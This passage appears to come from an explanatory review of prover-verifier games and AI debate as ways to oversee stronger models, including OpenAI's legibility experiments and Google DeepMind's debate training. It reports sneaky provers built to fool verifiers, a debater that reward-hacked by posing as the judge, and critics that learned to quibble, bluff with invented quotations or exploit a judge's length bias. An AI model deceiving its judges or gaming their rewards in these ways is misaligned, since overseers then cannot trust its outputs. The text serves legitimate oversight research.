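The order of play matters in such a game. Suppose the verifier ignores everything the prover sends, and the prover sends nonsense. The prover has no reason to send real proofs, since the verifier wouldn't read them, and the verifier has no reason to start reading nonsense. Neither changes strategy, even if a useful proof exists. If the verifier instead commits first to accepting only valid proofs, the prover's best reply is to send one whenever it can. The 2021 analysis therefore favours games in which the verifier moves first.

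*Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024), by Hammond and Adam-Day, extends these games to several provers and to zero-knowledge proofs. It uses small learned verifiers to check larger models, which the verifiers can question but not inspect. The theory describes the equilibria of such games, where neither side gains by changing its strategy, but it doesn't guarantee that training neural networks will reach one.

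A learned verifier also lacks the guarantee that made self-proving models attractive. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) distinguishes limiting false acceptance for every possible prover from limiting average error over a set of tasks. Developers have mainly used prover-verifier games to make a model's outputs easier to check, whereas a self-proving model must prove each answer at the time of use.

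### The price of a checkable solution

The largest of these games comes from OpenAI. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics. They first trained a prover only to give correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions became longer, included several ways of solving each problem, and eventually became mostly unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and less accurate.

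They then trained a second prover against a smaller verifier, in rounds:

1. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using solutions from the provers of earlier rounds.
2. The prover receives one of two roles. In the helpful role, it tries to write correct solutions that the verifier scores highly. In the sneaky role, it tries to write incorrect ones that the verifier scores highly.
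3. The new solutions join the training data for the next verifier, and the process repeats.

The same model plays both the honest and the dishonest prover, with different prompts, so the two have the same computing power. Soundness here means resistance to provers from the same family of models. This resembles an argument system, except that the evidence for soundness comes from attempted attacks instead of a cryptographic assumption.

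The reward has to favor honest solutions. In the most successful version, a solution gets −1 if its score is below the average for that problem. If it scores 0.5 above the average, it gets +0.5 when it fits the prover's role, helpful or sneaky, and −0.5 when it doesn't. Another version, which gave every solution that didn't fit its role the same penalty regardless of score, worked less well. This may be because the helpful and sneaky provers developed different styles, and the verifier learned to recognize the style instead of the errors.

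The researchers also tried rewarding the prover for its score alone. It eventually found wrong solutions that scored well, and its accuracy fell below 20%. Retraining the verifier on these solutions made it harder to fool, and some verifiers then withstood 8,000 training steps. But the researchers didn't have enough evidence that this reward made solutions easier for people to check.

The relative size of the two models mattered too:

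| Verifier's computing power relative to the prover's | Result |
|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Unstable training, with weak provers and poor legibility |
| 1/1,000 to about 1/63 | Similar, stable progress |
| Equal | Strong provers, but poor legibility and no gain in the verifier's robustness |

The ratios refer to the computation used in pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the smallest verifier couldn't check the solutions. When the models are equal, the sneaky prover may be able to predict the verifier's mistakes. The researchers couldn't rule out that better training settings would have fixed both problems.

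At the end of training, people could check the helpful prover's solutions just as well as the original model's, and the solutions were correct much more often. But the prover was less accurate than the one trained only for correctness. Researchers call this loss the legibility tax. Counting the honest prover's computing steps doesn't measure this loss, which comes from having to give up answers that it could find but couldn't explain to a weak verifier.

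Part of the legibility tax may arise because the prover's written reasoning served both as the work by which it found the answer and as the proof it gave the verifier. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, propose separating the two. They first train a solver for accuracy, then a "translator" that turns the solver's fixed solution into a form a weaker system can check. Delegation protocols work similarly, since the prover first runs the computation and then proves the result. The translator can't help, however, if no short checkable version of the solution exists.

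Kirchner and colleagues used fairly easy problems with known answers, and training both the prover and the verifier required those answers. They also found that people had more trouble judging the sneaky prover's later solutions, although this came from a pilot study with design flaws. Training that makes good solutions easier to check can therefore also produce a model that is better at misleading people.

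### Debates between language models

Early experiments often gave debaters a story and asked the judge questions about it without showing the judge the text. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Khan and colleagues (2024) got positive results in this kind of setting. An earlier study by Kenton and others (2024) had more mixed results when the debaters had no information hidden from the judge. A hidden text makes the honest debater's task easy, because it only has to find the right passage and quote it. The task is harder when the debaters themselves may be unable to solve the problem.

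The 2026 experiment at Google DeepMind used mathematics problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The debaters were two copies of a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Debater A wrote a solution, and debater B wrote a critique. The judge then voted eight times on whether A's final answer was correct. Each debater's reward was its share of the votes, so if six votes went to A, A received 0.75 and B received 0.25. Training updated only the debaters and didn't use the true answers.

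The researchers compared this with training A alone to satisfy the same judge. They also trained A on the true answers, to estimate the best result they could expect.

| Training | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Debate | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate recovered about 45% of the difference between the judge and the true answers. The gain of two percentage points is small, but without debate, A's accuracy later fell while its reward kept rising, which researchers call reward hacking. A learned to insert comments in which it posed as the judge. These appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With debate, accuracy stayed near its peak, which matters because a developer who doesn't know the true answers can't tell when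 to stop training.

Debater B's behaviour shows how a reward can discourage honesty. One version of B's instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, but doing so usually earned nothing, while a quibble about the wording of the problem could win one vote in eight, a reward of 0.125. Early in training B often conceded, but later it rarely did, whatever its instructions. In the theorems about debate, attacking a true argument gains nothing because the judge decides the disputed step correctly, but this no longer holds if the judge sometimes accepts a quibble.

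The debaters used the same model and could both reason in private, but B's critique had a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, while A's solution had none. Without a limit, B's critiques grew much longer and B won almost every debate, because the judge was biased towards long answers. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless something restricts them. But a limit of 150 words can also stop an honest critic from explaining a subtle error.

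In another test, the researchers gave B the true verdicts during training, and it learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones accurately. When they instead rewarded B for convincing the judge of the true verdict, it improved only slowly. B could find the truth but had trouble finding words that would persuade this judge. The researchers suspect that the judge was too hard to persuade or that its votes were too noisy for B to learn from.

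Part of the difficulty is that the judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, whereas in doubly-efficient debate B points to a wrong step and the judge checks only that step. A solution with a wrong step can still end in the right answer, so even after a good critique the judge might have to solve the problem itself. The experiment doesn't test prover-estimator debate, because B argued in words and didn't assign probabilities to A's claims.

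Other results were more encouraging. Even when the researchers told A to give wrong answers, training brought it to about the same peak accuracy, probably because solving the problem was the easier way to win. This is a mild test, since the bad behaviour came from a prompt rather than from training. The researchers also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words. With this judge, letting A reply to the critique brought accuracy almost to the level of a debate before the normal judge. But B often bluffed before the weaker judge, for example by inventing quotations from A's solution.

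Debate also took more training to reach its peak, because the researchers cut the learning rate by a factor of four to keep the two roles stable, and only half of each batch trained A to solve problems. Separate models for A and B might interfere with each other less, but they would need twice the memory.

Other recent experiments suggest that these results depend on the setting. Kenton and colleagues describe a similar study by Wells and others (2026), in which the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. That study limited the solver's reasoning to 768 tokens because its model could otherwise solve most of the problems. Kenton and colleagues also report that, in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), debate without further training helped only if the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

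An AI judge may also be a poor substitute for a person. The main finding of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) is its title. If that holds more widely, experiments with AI judges could underestimate how much debate helps people. The paper also tests panels of different judges, because a single judge's systematic errors can let a dishonest debater win.

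### The safety case for debate

Before deploying a system, a developer can make a safety case, a structured argument that the system is unlikely to cause significant harm in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines one for a system trained with debate. The sketch breaks a claim about the system's safety into subclaims. If the subclaims don't logically imply the claim, the developer has to explain why they are enough. The paper concludes that its argument "is not strong with current techniques", and that developers need much better techniques before they can rely on such arguments.

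Any argument of this kind depends on the model being able to win honestly with the compute it has. The doubly-efficient debate theorem supports this assumption for arguments that a debater can write out in full, and the prover-estimator debate theorem supports it for stable arguments. The experimental support comes mostly from mathematics problems with short, definite answers. Kenton and colleagues warn that in subjective tasks, a judge may find it much harder to tell a persuasive argument from a sound one.

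The argument also requires that a model earning a high reward be honest, and the evidence for this step is weaker. In the Google DeepMind experiment, debate slowed reward hacking, but B still learned to quibble and A still sometimes took shortcuts. At the peak, about a quarter of A's answers to new problems were wrong. Most of these errors may reflect hard problems, since training on the true answers reached only 77.3% accuracy. But final accuracy doesn't distinguish honest mistakes from attempts to fool the judge.

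Honesty may also require more computation as models take on harder tasks. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes research on alignment safety cases for paying too little attention to the rest of a system's life. In established safety-critical industries, engineers use a safety case to reduce risks throughout a system's life. For a system trained with debate, this would mean retesting whenever its tasks change, to check whether an honest debater can still win.
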